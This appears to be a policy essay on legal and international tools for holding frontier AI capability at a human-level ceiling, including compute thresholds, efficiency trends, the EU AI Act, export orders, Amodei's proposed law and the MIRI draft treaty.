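When Aguirre proposed his training limit in March 2025, no AI system's training run had reached it. By December 2026 it would have restricted very little. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, or less than a tenth of the limit. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could be exceptions.

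Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at L has to fall after t years to

L ÷ g^t

to hold capability still. At sixfold a year, it must fall to one thirty-sixth of its starting value in two years. Aguirre's limit, adjusted at this rate from March 2025 to December 2026, would be about 4 × 10^25.

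Estimates of g vary a lot, though, and a regulator would have to choose one in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold a year. A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for sixtyfold. A commenter objects that this result depends mainly on including models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The table shows how far a limit of 10^26 would have to fall at each rate.

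| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If the regulator assumed that efficiency tripled each year and it actually rose sixfold, the limit would be four times too high after two years. Developers could then build models that exceed the intended level by about nine months of efficiency gains.

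Two effects might slow the fall. First, many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might improve efficiency fourfold at 10^25 operations but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. A sixfold gain at the frontier could therefore be much smaller for developers working under a low limit. Second, researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes this in its model, where restricting computing power also slows efficiency gains. This effect helps only if the law restricts experiments as well as the final training run, because a developer with a million chips can still do a huge number of small experiments under a limit on the size of each run.

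Falling hardware prices make enforcement harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 7.8 every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in two years, an amount thousands of companies could afford.

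Limits on the compute used to run AI also weaken over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

A regulator could test the best models trained just below the compute limit and lower the limit whenever those models approach human level. The tests would then define the ceiling, and the compute limit would only determine which models to test. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues for using compute thresholds this way. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs misses some capable models, and that relying on it alone left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's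 AI safety law, SB 53, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

### Powers governments already have

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. An American executive order had set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

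Caputo doubted such thresholds would last, because he thought companies were gaining less from larger pretraining runs and more from reasoning. He was too pessimistic about pretraining, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than ever in 2026. But he was right about the thresholds, which can miss much of what a model gains after pretraining.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The largest fine is 3% of annual global turnover (about eleven days of sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier model of two developers, a fine that small would probably not deter a company from breaking a ceiling, because a better AI model could bring in far more.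 Losing the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

Neither penalty stops a company from building a stronger model in California and using it there. Aguirre notes that the Act restricts deployment in the EU but does not prevent development, and that it exempts military AI. A developer that could not sell such a model in Europe could still use it to design its next one.

The American government showed how quickly a state can take a model off the market when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and that the company complied but disputed the reasons. Anthropic disabled both models for every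 customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

The order lasted less than three weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began returning the next day. No new law was necessary. But export controls govern who may use a technology, and this order, as Chen describes it, did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training stronger ones. It also applied only to Anthropic, which for those weeks was in the position of a developer that had accepted a limit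 alone while its rivals went on selling their best models.

### Amodei's proposed federal law

In the second of his pacing essays, Amodei outlines a federal law that would require developers to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a well-defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

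The law would also require a company that trained a significantly more capable model to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to enhance future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, models gain about 2.3 to 3.5 points in 60 to 90 days, so the instances doing AI research would be that much weaker than the company's best model.

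Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain distributions, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if it lasted, would cause about a quarter as much delay. The AI Futures Project welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait.

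The waiting period covers the instances where a ceiling matters most, but it only keeps them a fixed time behind the frontier. If frontier systems are well above human level, these instances will be too.

The power to block models could do more. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lawmakers could set those thresholds at the level of a skilled professional in deception, hacking and AI research. They would also have to remove the exception for better safety to turn this into a ceiling. That small change to the text would greatly affect companies, since no amount of safety work would then allow them to sell a stronger instance.

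Lifland supports giving the government this power because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He also expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. To control the pace of AI development, he prefers a cap on research computing, which requires fewer such judgements but can't keep models below a fixed ceiling.

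Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. A bill's prospects in Congress have improved because, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. But President Trump could veto a bill, and he said when he announced the White House Accord that AI firms should police themselves.

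### Which laws could state a human-level ceiling

Only two of these proposals could refer to human ability directly. One is Amodei's power to block, with permanent thresholds. The other is in a less prominent part of Aguirre's plan, on liability.

Aguirre would impose strict liability on developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. They would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. But a developer could face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was "weak", which he defines as roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks. A collective's chemist and statistician instances could each qualify as weak, although a court would have to decide whether to treat the collective as a single system.

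This gives developers a commercial reason to stay under the ceiling, since a company that exceeded it would pay more for insurance and worry its directors. But a rich company might decide the profits were worth the risk, and if its model caused a catastrophe, the damages would be too large to collect.

| Legal tool | What it limits | Could it state a human-level ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | operations that go into a model | no, it approximates one if the regulator keeps lowering it |
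| Limit on running compute | speed and size of a connected system | no, it mostly restricts the collective |
| EU AI Act | systemic risk from models on the European market | not as written, though the Commission could act against a model that exceeded one |
| Export order | who may use a model | no |
| Waiting period | how soon a new model may do AI research | no, the permitted level rises with the frontier |
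| Power to block models | models above chosen capability thresholds | yes, if the thresholds are permanent |
| Liability exemption for weak systems | who pays for harm | yes, but developers may choose to pay |

A workable law would probably combine several of these. For example, a developer planning a run above 10^25 operations would register it, and evaluators would compare the finished configurations with professionals in each listed ability. An agency would then block any configuration that exceeded the limit, even for internal use. The agency would also need to lower the registration threshold every year, or capable models would soon fall below it.

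### Open-weight models and distillation

A law of this kind would bind American companies, but customers could soon get stronger instances elsewhere. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If American developers stopped at today's level and Chinese progress continued as before, anyone could download a stronger model by the spring.

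Chinese progress might not continue as before, because some of it depends on distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. An unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

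This disagreement affects how long a ceiling could last. If the official is right, capping American models would also slow their Chinese competitors, which would have nothing stronger to copy, and the ceiling might last considerably longer than three months. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would slow down for a while and then pass the ceiling on their own. They also have a strong reason to learn to do without distillation if American companies stop improving their models.

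Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. If such a model exceeds a skilled professional at something on the list, such as hacking, restricting future training is not enough. The government would also have to control who runs the model, by monitoring data centres and perhaps much smaller groups of chips.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Proposals for an international limit are older than most of these models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, produced a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to halt the advance towards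 superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using the AI they have.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and recruit as many other countries as possible. It has four main parts.

- **Training limits.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- **Chip monitoring.** Governments find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips.
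- **Limits on research.** Members prohibit research that advances general AI or would help people evade monitoring. They check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Specialised work, such as on self-driving cars, remains legal.
- **Response to violations.** Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If somebody is still working towards superintelligence, they begin with diplomacy and sanctions and may escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

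A calculation shows how the first three parts depend on each other. Suppose each of 16 H100s manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days but need about five years for 10^24, so a hidden group of this size can't do much harm. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after two years, work that once took 10^24 operations takes about 2.8 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips can perform in 50 days. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Even at the threefold yearly gain they assume, they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

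They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing 7.2-fold on its own. A jump like that could make an agreement unsafe with little warning, whereas steady progress would give members time to react.

The 10^24 limit is strict by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. But one more year of sixfold efficiency gains would let a developer train an equally good model with about 7 × 10^23 operations, just within the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that delay lets developers train more capable models within the limit.

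The agreement might produce something similar to a human-level ceiling, though it would not set one. People could still run as many copies of existing models as the chips in monitored data centres allowed, but no new model would be much stronger. The result would be large collectives of instances that no longer improved individually. However, the ceiling would be whatever level developers had reached when the agreement took effect. In late 2026, that level is already above skilled professionals in mathematics and some engineering.

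That timing also affects how much the agreement has to control. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anybody trains a model that is dangerous to run, because governing such a model would require more invasive controls, covering how it is run as well as training. A human-level ceiling can no longer be set that early for some abilities, because existing models already exceed human level in them.

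### Plan A and the case against a halt

The AI Futures Project treats the MIRI draft as one possible deal, Plan S, and sets out another, Plan A. Lifland describes both as ways to slow AI development internationally. backslashN explains that under Plan A, AI development continues and algorithmic discoveries can be public, because governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Progress in the monitored clusters has to be fast enough to reach safe advanced AI before small, unmonitored clusters also become dangerous.

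The same efficiency gains that force a compute limit downwards also shorten the time Plan A has. backslashN considers Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for Plan A and most other agreements that rely on verifying compute, since frontier models seem to need less compute than people had thought. But if the strongest models used well over 10^26 operations, as the commenter suspects, governments have somewhat more time.

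Plan A would fit a human-level ceiling less well than the MIRI draft, because it assumes models will keep improving. But it would create the monitoring that a ceiling needs. Once governments knew where the large clusters were and what ran on them, they could in principle agree to cap each instance there at a chosen level. They would still have to stop efficiency gains from spreading to unmonitored machines, and publishing the algorithms would make that harder.

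Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

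Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while preserving the American lead through export controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on the subject, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. Parekh notes that Nvidia's Huang has opposed Amodei all year on China and open models.

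They disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might get that time from its own lead and better export controls. If the work takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China can provide enough time. Nobody has good evidence on this, because nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

Their disagreement hardly matters for a human-level ceiling, because an indefinite ceiling would outlast any American lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. Even someone who shares Amodei's optimism about alignment would need an international agreement to keep a ceiling.

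### What could go wrong with international restraint

Carlsmith supports a serious effort to make restraint possible but thinks its advocates should admit that it can do harm. He is more optimistic about domestic law than about enforcement between countries, because governments already make airlines and nuclear plants meet safety standards before they operate. No authority can impose such standards on every country. He doubts that creating one would be wise even if it made AI safer, since a body able to overrule every government would be dangerous too.

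The concentration of power is one of his two main worries. An agreement has to specify who may hold large numbers of chips and who may do advanced research, which gives those people an enormous advantage over everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. A human-level ceiling would reduce that danger but would not limit the number of instances. Without breaking the rule, a government with ten million instances at professional level could watch its citizens or plan a war far better than one with ten thousand.

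Carlsmith's other main worry is that democracies might hold back and lose ground to authoritarian governments that don't. This is close to Amodei's objection, but Carlsmith does not conclude that a halt is impossible. He points out that countries have used treaties, inspections and shared norms to control chemical and nuclear weapons, and that the concentrated supply of chips gives them unusual leverage over AI. They could even build their data centres in places where other countries could easily destroy them if cooperation broke down. A country caught exceeding the ceiling would then risk losing the machines its stronger instances run on.

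Badly designed restraint could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. An agreement that banned most AI work would stop much of the research the delay was meant to make time for. A human-level ceiling has the advantage that large numbers of instances, each as capable as a skilled professional, could keep working on alignment. Researchers would therefore not need special permission to build stronger instances until they ran out of problems that capped ones could solve.

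Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed. For a ceiling, that means tracking chips, testing models against professionals and giving an agency the authority to block internal use. Governments would need years to set these up, but at the present lag of open-weight models, one would pass a domestic ceiling about three months after a government imposed it.
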